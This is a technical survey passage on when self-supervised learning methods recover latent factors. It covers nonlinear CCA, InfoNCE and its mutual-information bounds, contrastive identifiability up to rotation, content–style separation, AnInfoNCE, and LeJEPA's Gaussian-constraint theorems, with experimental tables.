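Earlier guarantees for nonlinear CCA assumed less about the distribution of the factors and also recovered less. Lyu and colleagues (2022), whose result Karakasis and Saad explain, assume that each view is an invertible function of shared content g and its own private content. For example, two photographs might show the same object against different backgrounds. They also assume that g and the two private parts are independent, but g can have any distribution. Features that match across the views then recover g up to an invertible map.

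If g consists of an object's position p and brightness b, the features might therefore be p + b³ and b. A linear classifier that works well on p and b could fail on these features, and distances between inputs in feature space could change arbitrarily.

This ambiguity arises because g is identical in both views, so every function of it has a correlation of 1 with its counterpart, as 1ᵏ = 1 for every degree k. Han and colleagues give the simplest case, in which both views are the same Gaussian variable X. The features X and (X² − 1)/√2 both reach the maximum, and no rotation or reflection turns one into the other. Correlation alone therefore cannot single out the linear solution. It can in their theorem because the factors change somewhat between the views, which weakens the correlation of a polynomial more as its degree rises.

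The two theorems also recover different things. Lyu and colleagues recover only what the views share. In the model Han and colleagues use for most of their experiments, a factor is the sum of a common part c and a part specific to the view, so s = a + c in the first view and s′ = b + c in the second. The first encoder recovers a + c up to an affine map, not c.

Affine recovery also depends on whether a factor or some transformation of it is Gaussian. Suppose the logarithm of an object's brightness is jointly Gaussian across the views. If the theorem's other conditions hold, CCA recovers the logarithm up to an affine map, but brightness is a nonlinear function of the features. Contrastive guarantees make different assumptions about the factors' distribution, and some guarantee recovery of individual factors rather than recovery only up to a rotation.

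## Contrastive learning and the InfoNCE loss

Unlike correlation, mutual information is the same whether a feature equals a factor p or p³, so maximising it cannot distinguish between them. In the late 2010s, researchers nevertheless described several successful self-supervised methods as maximising the mutual information between the features of two views. These methods used the InfoNCE loss, which only bounds mutual information, and their guarantees depend on properties of InfoNCE that mutual information does not share.

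### Every invertible encoder is optimal

Let X and Y be the two views, and let f and g be their encoders. Anyone who knows X also knows f(X), so the information X gives about Y splits into two parts:

I(X;Y) = I(f(X);Y) + I(X;Y|f(X))

The last term cannot be negative, so I(f(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y). Applying the same step to Y gives I(f(X);g(Y)) ≤ I(X;Y), so the outputs of any pair of encoders share at most as much information as the views do.

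If both encoders are invertible, then X is a function of f(X) and Y is a function of g(Y), so the reverse inequality I(X;Y) ≤ I(f(X);g(Y)) also holds. The two quantities are therefore equal, and every pair of invertible encoders attains the maximum. For images, an encoder that outputs the raw pixels is as good as one that scrambles them invertibly. Some non-invertible encoders also attain the maximum, provided they discard only information that is irrelevant to the other view.

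*On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* uses PNG files to illustrate the problem. Lossless compression preserves all the information in an image, but the compressed file would be much harder for most programs to use than the pixels.

### Experiments with tied encoders

The experiments in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* split MNIST images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves and gave each half to a different encoder. A linear classifier then predicted the digit from the features of the top half. A linear classifier given raw pixels instead recognised about 85% of digits, and a network trained with labels reached about 94%.

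In one experiment, both encoders were RealNVP networks, which are invertible whatever their weights. Every setting of the weights therefore maximised the true mutual information, which stayed constant throughout training. Training still raised the estimate of mutual information, and a classifier did better on the learned features than on raw pixels. In another experiment, adversarial training pushed an invertible encoder towards features that the classifier could not use, and accuracy fell below that on raw pixels. Both encoders had the maximum mutual information, so mutual information cannot explain the difference in accuracy.

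Further experiments varied the *critic*, the function that scores how well two features match. More flexible critics gave tighter bounds on mutual information but produced worse features. When a convolutional encoder and a fully connected one reached the same value of the bound, the convolutional encoder's features were easier to classify. The paper concludes that much of the success of these methods comes from the architecture and the estimator, and suggests that they are better understood as *metric learning*, which places similar items close together. Half-digits are a very small test by present standards, but the result for invertible encoders does not depend on scale, because they all preserve exactly the same mutual information.

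### The InfoNCE loss and its similarity score

InfoNCE turns dependence into a guessing game. The encoder receives an *anchor* x, a *positive* x⁺ that is another view of the same thing, and M *negatives* drawn at random from the data. It has to make the positive stand out. In the usual version, every feature vector f(x) has length 1, and the similarity of two inputs is

s(x,y) = f(x)·f(y)/τ

where the *temperature* τ is a positive number. The loss is

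L = E[−log( e^(s(x,x⁺)) / (e^(s(x,x⁺)) + Σᵢ e^(s(x,xᵢ⁻))) )]

An encoder that gives all K = M + 1 candidates the same similarity has a loss of log K. For an encoder with loss L, log K − L is a lower bound on the mutual information between the views. This bound cannot exceed log K, so with 256 candidates it stays below 8 bits however much information the views share.

As the number of negatives grows, the bound approaches

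E[s(x,x⁺)] − E[log E[e^(s(x,x⁻))]]

where the inner average is over negatives. The first term, *alignment*, is high when positive pairs have similar features. The second is low when features spread out over the sphere, a property known as *uniformity*.

Because similarity is a dot product, InfoNCE can distinguish between encoders that preserve the same mutual information. For example, the only latent factor in a photograph might be whether the camera faced north, east, south or west, with equal probability. The second view faces the same way half of the time and each neighbouring direction a quarter of the time, so the views share 0.5 bits of information. Two encoders both place the four directions at quarter-turn intervals on a circle, but the first keeps them in compass order and the second swaps east and south. Positive pairs have an average dot product of 0.5 under the first encoder and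 0.25 under the second, because the swap puts some neighbouring directions on opposite sides of the circle. The uniformity term is the same for both. With τ = 1, the InfoNCE bound is 0.37 bits for the first encoder and 0.01 bits for the second, although both are invertible and preserve all 0.5 bits.

A sufficiently flexible critic could learn to correct for the two directions that the second encoder swapped, and the two encoders would then have the same loss again. This may be why tighter bounds produced worse features in the MNIST experiments. A dot-product critic cannot make this correction, but rotating or reflecting the whole circle still leaves the loss unchanged because it preserves every dot product.

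Li, Pogodin and colleagues, in *Self-Supervised Learning with Kernel Dependence Maximization*, argue that InfoNCE is better understood as an approximation to a different measure of dependence. The *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) applies nonlinear functions to two variables and measures the size of the covariance between the results. With suitable functions it is zero exactly when the variables are independent, as mutual information is, but it also depends on distances between feature values. For features z and the identity of the image they came from, it is proportional to

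E[k(z,z⁺)] − E[k(z,z′)]

Here k is a similarity function (or *kernel*), z and z⁺ come from the same image, and z′ comes from a randomly drawn image.

Li and colleagues give an example with two inputs, A and B. One encoder maps A to 0 and B to 1. Another maps A randomly to 0 or 2 and B randomly to 1 or 3, so the two inputs alternate along the line. The mutual information between two features of the same input is 1 bit for both encoders. But with the kernel e^(−(z − z′)²), the difference above is 0.32 for the first encoder and 0.12 for the second.

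Li and colleagues connect this measure with InfoNCE by expanding the uniformity term around the average similarity. To second order, the loss equals half the variance of the similarities minus the kernel dependence, up to a constant. The expansion assumes that similarities vary little, which may not be true at low temperatures. For features spread evenly over a sphere in three dimensions at τ = 0.3, the uniformity term is 1.43 nats, but the approximation gives 1.85. Comparing InfoNCE with the kernel measure explains why InfoNCE does not share the invariance of mutual information, but it does not show whether the best features match the latent factors.

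### Recovery up to rotation

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that they do match, up to a rotation, under specific assumptions about the data. The latent factors form a vector z of length 1, and all directions are equally likely. An unknown invertible process turns z into an observation. The positive's latent vector z̃ follows a *von Mises–Fisher distribution* around z, the counterpart of a Gaussian on a sphere:

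p(z̃|z) = e^(κ z·z̃)/C

The parameter κ determines how close positives lie to their anchors, and C is the normalising constant. The encoder has as many features as there are latent coordinates and can compute any required function. We write h(z) for the features it computes from the observation that z produces.

The proof first rewrites the loss. Since the latent vectors are uniform, averaging over infinitely many negatives amounts to integrating over the whole sphere. Up to constants, the loss then equals the cross-entropy between the true distribution of positives and the distribution that the encoder implies:

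q(z̃|z) = e^(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ)/C_h(z)

Cross-entropy is lowest exactly when the two distributions are equal. They can be equal if τ = 1/κ, because the encoder with h(z) = z then gives the true distribution. (If κ is unknown, the network can learn to rescale its features.) Every optimum must therefore satisfy, for all z and z̃,

κ h(z)·h(z̃) − log C_h(z) = κ z·z̃ − log C

Setting z̃ = z makes both dot products 1, so C_h(z) = C for every z. The equation then reduces to h(z)·h(z̃) = z·z̃, so an optimal encoder preserves every inner product and therefore every distance.

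Zimmermann and colleagues complete the proof by extending a classical theorem about distance-preserving maps, but a short argument also works on a sphere. Let e₁, …, e_N be unit vectors along the axes of the latent space. Their images h(e₁), …, h(e_N) are also mutually perpendicular unit vectors, so they form axes for the features. The coordinate of h(z) along h(eᵢ) is h(z)·h(eᵢ) = z·eᵢ, which is the i-th coordinate of z. The encoder therefore only rotates or reflects the latent space, and all optima form one orbit.

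The encoder learns about distances between latent vectors from how positive pairs vary. Nearby latent vectors form positive pairs more often than distant ones, and the encoder has to reproduce these frequencies with dot products. Canonical correlation analysis also requires factors that change somewhat between the views.

A different similarity score can also remove the rotation ambiguity. Suppose the factors fill a box instead of a sphere, and the probability of a positive falls with the sum of the absolute differences between its factors and the anchor's. Rotating the points (0,0) and (1,0) by 45° increases this distance between them from 1 to 1.41, so rotations do not generally preserve it. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that, if the loss uses the same distance, every optimum recovers the individual factors up to order, sign and scale.

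They tested both results with ten factors and a randomly weighted network as the generating process. When all the assumptions held, a linear function of the features explained 99.4% of the variance of the factors, against 67% for a linear function of the raw observations. When the distribution of the factors or the positives didn't match the assumptions, the figure stayed between 98% and 99.9%. Recovery of individual factors depended more on the assumptions. The average correlation between each factor and its matching feature was at least 98.6% when they held. It fell to between 44% and 60% when the model's feature space was unbounded and either the true or the assumed distribution of positives was rotationally symmetric.

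Recovery also broke down when the overall distribution of the factors was more concentrated than the distribution of positives around an anchor, because positives then look like negatives. The other mismatches mostly changed the shape of the distributions and left all ten factors equally variable between views. Real augmentations rarely vary all factors equally; for example, recolouring a photograph can change its hues completely without moving anything in it.

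### Content that stays and style that changes

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, therefore divide the factors into *content*, which is identical in both views, and *style*, which may change. The factors can depend on one another, and content can influence style. They analyse an objective that rewards features for agreeing across the views and for having high entropy, which InfoNCE approximates when there are many negatives. With as many features as content factors, every optimum is an invertible function of the content alone. Perfect agreement excludes style, and maximum entropy prevents the encoder from discarding any content.

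As with shared content in canonical correlation analysis, the features can still distort the content in any smooth, invertible way.

In simulations with five content and five style factors, a nonlinear function of the features explained all the variance in content and 7% of the variance in style. When content influenced style, the explained variance in style rose to 80%, largely because style is then predictable from content.

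von Kügelgen and colleagues also rendered images of seven kinds of object with known positions, rotations and colours, a dataset they call Causal3DIdent. When views differed only by small crops, a classifier recognised 14% of the objects from the features, which is chance level for seven classes. The features recorded the background colour almost perfectly instead, since cropping leaves it intact. With crops and colour distortion together, the classifier recognised all the objects. The choice of augmentations thus decides what counts as content, and an encoder can satisfy the objective with a shared property that nobody intended.

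### The diversity condition

Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, show that when some factors stay fixed, every rotation can be suboptimal for InfoNCE, so it may not recover even the geometry of the other factors. Their *diversity condition* requires that, for almost every anchor z, positives can reach every region of latent space that contains data. Formally, any region with zero probability under the distribution of positives for z must also have zero probability under the overall distribution of latent vectors.

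The von Mises–Fisher distribution meets the condition because its density is positive everywhere on the sphere. For this case, Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove recovery up to rotation without assuming that the encoder is differentiable, an assumption the earlier proof needed. An augmentation that always leaves some factor unchanged violates the condition.

Suppose that z = (u,v), where u is identical in both views and v varies. On a globe, u could be the height above the plane of the equator and v the position within that plane, so a positive always has the same latitude as its anchor. Negatives still come from the whole globe. The proof considers the map

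h_λ(u,v) = (u, λv)/√(|u|² + λ²|v|²)

At λ = 1 this map changes nothing. When λ is slightly below 1, it moves every place towards the nearer pole, which is not a rotation. The similarity of a positive pair becomes

h_λ(z)·h_λ(z̃) = (|u|² + λ² v·ṽ)/(|u|² + λ²|v|²)

For example, if a place has u = 0.6 and |v| = 0.8, and its positive is a quarter of the way round the same latitude, their dot product rises from 0.36 at λ = 1 to 0.41 at λ = 0.9. Lowering λ raises the similarity of any pair for which ṽ differs from v and u is not zero, so alignment improves in proportion to 1 − λ.

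Moving places towards the poles makes the features less uniform, but a small move has no first-order effect on the uniformity term. This is because, when features cover the sphere evenly, the combined force of all the others on any one feature points straight out from the centre by symmetry, while the move is along the surface. The gain is proportional to 1 − λ and the increase in the uniformity term only to (1 − λ)², so a λ slightly below 1 gives a lower loss than λ = 1. Every rotation and reflection preserves all dot products and therefore has the same loss as λ = 1, so this distorted map has a lower loss than any of them.

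The map in the proof is only slightly distorted and preserves all the information. A flexible encoder can achieve a lower loss by ignoring v and winding u around the sphere, like thread around a ball, until it covers the surface almost evenly. Positive pairs then have the same features, and the features are close to uniform, so both terms of the loss approach their best possible values. This agrees with the result for content and style, since the features keep a distorted form of what positive pairs share and discard what varies between them.

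### Five generating processes

Zaliaduonis and colleagues tested their theory by passing latent vectors from an ordinary sphere through five generating processes. One leaves the vectors unchanged, one maps them linearly into seven dimensions, and one is a random invertible network. The *patches* process cuts the sphere into slices and rotates each by a different angle, and the *spiral* process twists the sphere around its vertical axis. They then trained a general-purpose encoder on the observations, either with all three latent coordinates varying between views or with the first one fixed. The table shows how well a linear function of the features predicted the latent coordinates (R²), averaged over five runs.

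| Process | All coordinates vary | One fixed | One fixed, corrected loss | One fixed, suited encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Linear | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Random network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 | none available |
| Patches | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Spiral | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

For the linear process, fixing one coordinate lowered R² from 1.00 to 0.05. If the features had kept the fixed coordinate in linear form and lost the other two, R² would still have been about 0.33. A linear function therefore could not recover even the fixed coordinate from the features.

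The training losses suggest that the encoder had found something close to the wound thread. With τ = 0.3 and 2,000 candidates, the lowest possible loss is about 5.70, and an undistorted encoder would score about 6.08. The general encoder reached 5.71 on the linear process, almost the global minimum, so poor optimisation cannot explain the result.

The *suited encoder* has the form of the inverse of the generating process. For the linear process, it applies a learned linear map and scales the result to length 1. Its loss of 6.04 was higher than the general encoder's, but its R² was 0.99. It can still compute the map h_λ, so some distortion is possible. Its dot products differed from the true ones by 0.046 on average, against 0.007 for the general encoder when all coordinates varied. However, it cannot wind one coordinate around the sphere. Users of real data don't know the form of the generating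 process, which they would need to design such an encoder.

The spiral result of 0.72 offers limited reassurance because the standard deviation across runs was 0.33. Adding latent dimensions did not help either. With ten coordinates and a linear process, fixing one lowered R² from 0.97 to 0.02. Fixing nine gave an R² of 0.30, perhaps because nine coordinates need less folding to cover the sphere.

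### A correction that permits the right answer

The distortion lowers the loss because positives share the anchor's latitude while negatives come from the whole globe. The corrected loss draws negatives, like positives, from the anchor's latitude. The true and implied distributions of positives then cover the same circle, and an undistorted encoder makes them equal when τ = 1/κ, so every rotation is optimal again.

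Other encoders are optimal too. Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove that rearranging latent space leaves the loss unchanged if it preserves both the overall distribution and the distribution of positives. For example, each latitude of the globe can be rotated by a different angle. Because the loss never compares places on different latitudes, an encoder can also fold the southern hemisphere onto the northern one, replacing u with |u|, without changing any dot product in the loss.

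Such a fold loses the sign of the fixed coordinate but preserves the other two, which gives an R² of about 0.67. The general encoder scored between 0.60 and 0.65 with the corrected loss, so it may have learned something similar. For the spiral process, the correction lowered the average R² from 0.72 to 0.62. Mixing the two kinds of negatives sometimes worked better than using either alone. On the patches process, R² peaked at 0.82 when 30% of the negatives came from the anchor's latitude.

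On real data, nobody knows which images share the anchor's fixed factors. Other augmentations of the same image can serve as negatives instead, but Zaliaduonis and colleagues present the corrected loss mainly as a diagnostic tool. This loss makes recovery possible, but different solutions can achieve the same loss, so the architecture has to determine which one training reaches.

They looked for the same interaction on CIFAR-10, using SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, to train three encoders of about 11 million parameters each. From most to least suited to images in structure, these were a convolutional network (ResNet-18), a vision transformer and a fully connected network. Each was trained with crops alone, with every augmentation except crops, and with all augmentations. A linear classifier did best with all augmentations for every encoder, although crops alone did nearly as well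 for the fully connected network. The convolutional network always came first and the fully connected one last, and the gap between them was much wider without crops.

This pattern fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. Convolutional networks usually do better than fully connected ones on images, whatever the training objective. Classification accuracy also does not measure recovery of latent factors, which are unknown for CIFAR-10. The wider gap without crops is stronger evidence, though crops may matter for reasons other than diversity.

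### Factors that vary by different amounts

Augmentations more often change factors by different amounts than change them all equally or leave some unchanged. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024) found in *InfoNCE* that features learned with the standard loss then tend to leave out the more variable factors. In simulations with five stable and five more variable factors, a linear function of the features explained almost none of the variance in the more variable group. Canonical correlation analysis failed in a similar way when the square of a stable factor displaced a less stable factor.

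Their alternative, AnInfoNCE, replaces the dot product with a weighted squared distance and learns one weight per feature:

s(x,y) = −Σᵢ wᵢ(fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(y))²

If positives follow the corresponding distribution, every optimum recovers the factors up to rotations among factors that vary equally. When all the factors vary by different amounts, no such rotation remains, much as unequal canonical correlations fix the order of the features. On digit images generated from ten factors of unequal variability, AnInfoNCE recovered 99.7% of the factors' variance, while InfoNCE recovered 77.4%.

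For real photographs, Rusak and colleagues tested whether a linear classifier could predict from the features which augmentations had been applied to an image. The classifier's accuracy, which would be 50% by chance, indirectly measures how much the encoder retains about the factors that augmentations change.

| Loss | CIFAR-10: object class | CIFAR-10: augmentations | ImageNet: object class | ImageNet: augmentations |
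|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 90.9% | 57.7% | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| AnInfoNCE | 88.4% | 80.5% | 59.0% | 79.3% |

AnInfoNCE retained more information about the augmentations than InfoNCE but made objects harder to classify. Rusak and colleagues attribute this trade-off to the augmentations. When they generated views of Causal3DIdent by changing the latent factors directly, AnInfoNCE recovered more of the factors and classified objects as well as InfoNCE did, but the trade-off returned with ordinary augmentations. For augmented digits, the distribution of positives in latent space can have two peaks, a case that none of the theorems covers.

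Using only one kind of augmentation removed the trade-off on Causal3DIdent. With colour changes alone, AnInfoNCE raised classification accuracy from 90% to 98% and the linear R² from 0.22 to 0.56. Simpler augmentations suit the theorem, but on CIFAR-10, training with colour changes alone reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 48.6%.

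## Joint-embedding prediction with a Gaussian constraint: LeJEPA

Contrastive learning uses negatives to stop the encoder from giving every input the same features. LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, instead constrains the distribution of the features. Training pulls the features of related views together and pushes the distribution of features across the whole dataset towards a standard Gaussian, whose coordinates are independent with mean zero and variance one. An encoder with a constant output would violate this constraint.

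LeJEPA is named after *joint-embedding predictive architectures* (JEPAs), which learn by predicting one view's features, rather than its pixels, from another view. Its Gaussian penalty, SIGReg, projects the features onto many random directions and compares the distribution along each direction with a one-dimensional Gaussian. This works because the features are standard Gaussian exactly when their projection onto every direction is standard Gaussian.

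In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove four theorems about when such an encoder recovers the latent factors and what the recovery is useful for. They checked the theorems in the proof assistant Lean, assuming some standard mathematical results.

### From distance to correlation

Let z stand for the n latent factors of one view, z′ for those of the other, and h(z) for the features that the encoder computes from the observation z produces. The training loss is the average squared distance

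L = E[‖h(z′) − h(z)‖²]

For features of unit variance, as with W-MSE, this distance equals

L = 2n − 2(E[h₁(z′)h₁(z)] + … + E[hₙ(z′)hₙ(z)])

Minimising the distance is therefore the same as maximising the sum of the correlations between views, so LeJEPA is a dependence objective. It amounts to nonlinear canonical correlation analysis (CCA) with one encoder for both views and a Gaussian constraint, which is stricter than CCA's requirement that the features be white.

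### Gaussian factors with a common correlation

The recovery theorem assumes independent standard Gaussian factors that change between views according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the same for every factor. The observation must determine the factors, and the encoder must be flexible enough and have exactly n features. Klindt and colleagues prove that L is then at least 2(1 − ρ)n, and that an encoder reaches this minimum only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection.

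The proof uses the same Hermite polynomials as the analysis of CCA, so any nonlinear share of a feature's variance lowers its correlation between views. With ρ = 0.9, a feature that is 80% linear and 20% quadratic has a correlation of 0.882. At the optimum, the features also change between views in the same way as the factors, with the same ρ and amount of noise.

This proof needs only white features, so the result is close to a special case of Han and colleagues' theorem, whose condition on the correlations holds when all the correlations are equal. The more novel parts of the paper are its converse and its error bound.

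Constraining the features to be Gaussian is not enough to recover the underlying factors without also aligning the views. Suppose two factors follow a standard two-dimensional Gaussian, and an unknown process rotates each point around the centre by an angle proportional to its distance from the centre. This mixes the two factors, but the distribution is still exactly the standard Gaussian. The raw observations therefore already satisfy the constraint, and only the alignment of views can undo the mixing.

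### Why the converse singles out the Gaussian

For the converse, Klindt and colleagues consider a broader class of worlds, in which the factors are independent, have the same distribution in both views, and change by z′ᵢ = mᵢ(zᵢ) + ηᵢ, where mᵢ can be any function and the noise ηᵢ does not depend on zᵢ. If every white optimum in such a world is linear in the factors, the factors must be Gaussian.

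Under LeJEPA's exact constraint, this conclusion follows directly from a theorem of Cramér, which states that a sum of independent variables is Gaussian only if each of them is. No linear function of independent non-Gaussian factors can therefore satisfy the constraint. The case where features only have to be white is more interesting.

White features maximise correlation by matching the *eigenfunctions* of the change between views, which are functions φ whose expected value in the second view is a multiple of their value in the first, E[φ(z′)|z] = λφ(z). The non-constant eigenfunction with the largest λ is the most predictable function of the factor. It is always monotonic, so it preserves the order of the factor's values but may stretch some parts of the range and compress others.

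A simple case is an object that drifts at random between walls at −1 and 1 and is equally likely to be anywhere between them. The first eigenfunction of its position x is sin(πx/2), which rises from one wall to the other but flattens near both. Two objects near the same wall soon have nearly the same distribution of positions, so the most predictable feature has nearly the same value for both.

To find out when the eigenfunction is linear, the proof treats the change as a continuous diffusion with noise of constant strength K. If p is the density of the factor, its average drift at z is K(log p)′(z). The drift of a linear function az + b is a times this, and an eigenfunction must drift back towards zero in proportion to its own value:

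aK(log p)′(z) = −λ(az + b)

In continuous time, λ is the rate of decay. Only a Gaussian factor returns to its mean at a speed proportional to its distance from that mean, because such a return makes the slope of log p a straight line and log p a downward parabola.

The converse requires noise that does not depend on the factor. Han and colleagues obtain linear recovery for Poisson factors, which are not Gaussian. In their experiments, each view's factor is the sum of a shared count with mean 1 and a private count with mean 2. Given a first-view factor of s, the second has mean 2 + s/3, which is linear in s, but its variance is 2 + 2s/9. The noise therefore grows with the factor, so the converse does not cover the Poisson model.

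### Factors that change at different speeds

Klindt and colleagues also discuss factors with unequal correlations but do not extend their theorem to them. They derive a condition on the speeds of change that is equivalent to the one for CCA, which requires the smallest correlation to exceed the square of the largest. They describe equal correlations as necessary, but their own condition does not require this, since correlations of 0.9 and 0.85 would satisfy it. When they trained an encoder on factors with different correlations, it replaced the faster factor with a quadratic function of the slower one, as CCA does when the condition fails.

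LeJEPA's exact constraint excludes this solution, so the encoder can have met it only approximately. One might hope that a strictly enforced constraint would bring back the linear solution. A calculation with two factors, s₁ and s₂, whose correlations are r₁ > r₂, shows that it does not always do so. Starting from the linear solution, move every point for a short time t with velocity

(−s₁s₂, s₁² − 1)/√2

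This flow keeps the distribution exactly Gaussian while adding a little of the square of s₁ to the second feature. To second order in t, it changes the sum of the correlations by

t²[r₁² − r₂ − r₁(1 − r₂)/2]

White features would gain r₁² − r₂ from the square, and the last term is the amount lost by keeping the features Gaussian, which requires bending the first feature too. With correlations of 0.9 and 0.5, the bracket is 0.085, so the linear solution is not optimal even under the exact constraint. With 0.9 and 0.7, it is −0.025, so the Gaussian constraint prevents this particular distortion from improving on the linear solution, although white features would already have dropped the second factor. Whether some larger distortion would still do better is an open question.

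### Close to the optimum

Training never reaches the exact minimum, so Klindt and colleagues also bound the error of an encoder that comes close. Let δ be the amount by which the loss exceeds that of a linear encoder with the same total variance. Let ε measure how far the features are from white, as the square root of the summed squared differences between their covariance matrix and the identity. For Gaussian factors with a common correlation, there is then a rotation or reflection Q such that

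E[‖h(z) − Qz‖²] ≤ D + (ε + D)²,  D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ))

Moving one unit of variance from linear to nonlinear terms raises the loss by at least 2ρ(1 − ρ), so the nonlinear terms have a total variance of at most D. The remaining linear part is then within ε + D of a rotation, because the features are nearly white.

With two factors and ρ = 0.95, for example, the minimum loss is 0.2. If training ends 1% above this minimum with perfectly white features, the error is at most 0.022, or about 1% of the features' total variance. With ρ = 0.3, the same 1% excess allows an error of up to 3.6% of the variance. This may partly explain why recovery improved with ρ in most of the experiments.

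In practice, whitening was easy to achieve. Encoders trained with too much weight on the Gaussian penalty had almost perfectly white features but recovered nothing. Among encoders that had converged, the alignment loss was the best single predictor of recovery.

The theorems also require as many features as factors. If there are fewer features and the factors all have the same correlation ρ, the objective does not determine which directions the features represent. For example, a single feature for two factors could be z₁, z₂ or 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂, all of which have correlation ρ. With more features than factors, the additional ones must either collapse or carry redundant information, and Klindt and colleagues leave the consequences for LeJEPA as an open problem. They also do not derive how much data training needs. Most of their experiments drew new samples at every step, which avoids the risk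 that features become perfectly correlated on a memorised sample.

### Planning with rotated features

JEPAs are popular in robotics, where a program uses the features to plan. The fourth theorem states that rotating the factors does not change the best plan if it does not change the costs. Suppose a robot must bring its state close to a goal while using little energy. Rotating the state and the goal together preserves the distance between them, so the same sequence of actions has the same cost in both coordinate systems. A planner therefore finds the same actions with the features as with the true factors.

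A penalty on one factor, such as the angle of the wrist, changes under rotation, so the engineer would first have to find the direction in feature space that corresponds to that factor. The theorem also assumes that the planner knows how actions change the features. A robot would have to learn this from data, and none of the four theorems guarantees that it can.

### From two factors to 1,024

Klindt and colleagues first trained a general-purpose network on various nonlinear mixtures of two Gaussian factors. The best settings gave an R² above 0.97, but the encoder recovered nothing when the Gaussian penalty made up half of the loss, and penalty weights below 0.0001 were too small.

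A larger test used between 2 and 1,024 factors with ρ = 0.95. An invertible network mixed the factors, and the encoder had the form of that network's inverse. The table shows how much of the factors' variance a linear function of the raw observations could explain, and the same for features trained with each of three objectives.

| Factors | Raw observations | LeJEPA | VICReg | InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
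| 2 | 0.78 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 0.73 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| 128 | 0.74 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.57 |
| 1,024 | 0.76 | 0.9996 | 0.9996 | 0.72 |

At 1,024 factors, InfoNCE did worse than the raw observations. This version of the loss compared features with a fixed-width Gaussian kernel, e^(−distance²). Squared distances grow with the number of features, so the similarities of both positive and negative pairs became too small for the computer to represent, and the gradient vanished. The figures therefore reflect an unsuitable kernel width, and a wider kernel would probably fix the problem.

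LeJEPA's near-perfect scores are also partly due to the experiment's design. The weight of the Gaussian penalty was 0.000001, a hundredth of the weight needed in the two-factor experiments, which suggests that the matched encoder made the problem much easier. The test shows that optimisation can succeed with many factors when the encoder's form is known, but this form is never known for real images.

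To test the converse, Klindt and colleagues varied the distribution of two factors from heavy-tailed through Gaussian to nearly uniform. Recovery, measured by R², was best at the Gaussian for LeJEPA, VICReg and InfoNCE. VICReg deteriorated sharply for heavy tails, while LeJEPA and InfoNCE were more tolerant. However, a high R² does not mean that the features were linear. In the example of the object between two walls, a linear function of sin(πx/2) explains 98.6% of the variance in position, even though the feature is visibly curved. The theorem rules out exact linearity but gives little information about the size of the departure.

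### A simulated robot arm

The most realistic test of the theorems used Reacher, a simulated robot arm with a shoulder and a wrist joint. The encoder received only small images of the arm, and the two joint angles were the latent factors. In one condition, Klindt and colleagues drew the angles from a Gaussian and generated pairs as the theorem assumes. In the other, they took pairs of frames from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy controlled the arm.

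| Training pairs | R², features from angles | R², angles from features |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, ρ = 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian, ρ = 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Gaussian, ρ = 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Policy, 1 frame apart | −0.39 | shoulder 0.71, wrist −0.03 |
| Policy, 8 frames apart | 0.50 | shoulder 0.80, wrist 0.78 |
| Policy, 64 frames apart | 0.44 | shoulder 0.55, wrist 0.77 |

Klindt and colleagues emphasise that R² never exceeded 0.5 for the policy's trajectories, but this is the figure for predicting features from angles. For predicting angles from features, which is what a user who wants to recover the angles needs, the best R² was about 0.8. All encoders were also tested on the same images, which had Gaussian joint angles. This favoured the encoders trained on Gaussian pairs, because the policy visits different positions.

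The trajectories violate several of the theorem's assumptions, so the drop cannot be attributed to non-Gaussian factors alone. The wrist angle was nearly uniform, and the two joints had different correlations. The shoulder could also turn past a full circle, after which the image no longer determines the angle. The unequal correlations probably do not explain the whole drop, because recovery was still poor at 64 frames, where the correlations were 0.915 and 0.863. These values satisfy the condition for Gaussian factors, since 0.863 exceeds 0.915², or 0.837.

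Klindt and colleagues also used these encoders to test planning. They drew a straight line between the features of a start image and those of a goal image, then replaced each point on the line with the closest of 10,000 stored images. If the features are a rotation of the arm's joint angles, the angles should also follow a straight path. Over 30 pairs of images, the paths from the best Gaussian-trained encoder were statistically indistinguishable from those based on the true angles, while the policy-trained encoder gave longer paths. The experiment tests the geometry of the features, but no robot carried out the plans.

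Klindt and colleagues advise collecting training data through exploration that resembles a random walk in all directions. The results support this for the arm, but a robot that explores at random may rarely reach the situations that matter for its task.

### Two very different scores for VICReg

VICReg recovered over 99.9% of the variance here but only about 15% in the experiments of Han and colleagues, who also used Gaussian factors. Neither paper explains the difference. The number of factors cannot be the cause, because they used 10 and VICReg did well here with both 8 and 16.

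| | Klindt and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between views | 0.95 for every factor | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Generating process | the same for both views | different for each view |
| Encoder | one, with the form of the true inverse | two general-purpose networks |
| VICReg's R² | over 99.9% | about 15% |

Methods that exactly whiten the features succeeded on the same data, so weak correlations and general-purpose encoders do not prevent recovery by themselves. The failure probably comes from combining them with VICReg's penalties, which encourage whiteness but do not enforce it.

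VICReg penalises the squared distance between views, any shortfall of a feature's standard deviation below 1, and the squared covariances between features. Consider a feature with standard deviation a and correlation r between views. With VICReg's standard weights, which are equal for distance and standard deviation, its cost is proportional to

2(1 − r)a² + (1 − a)

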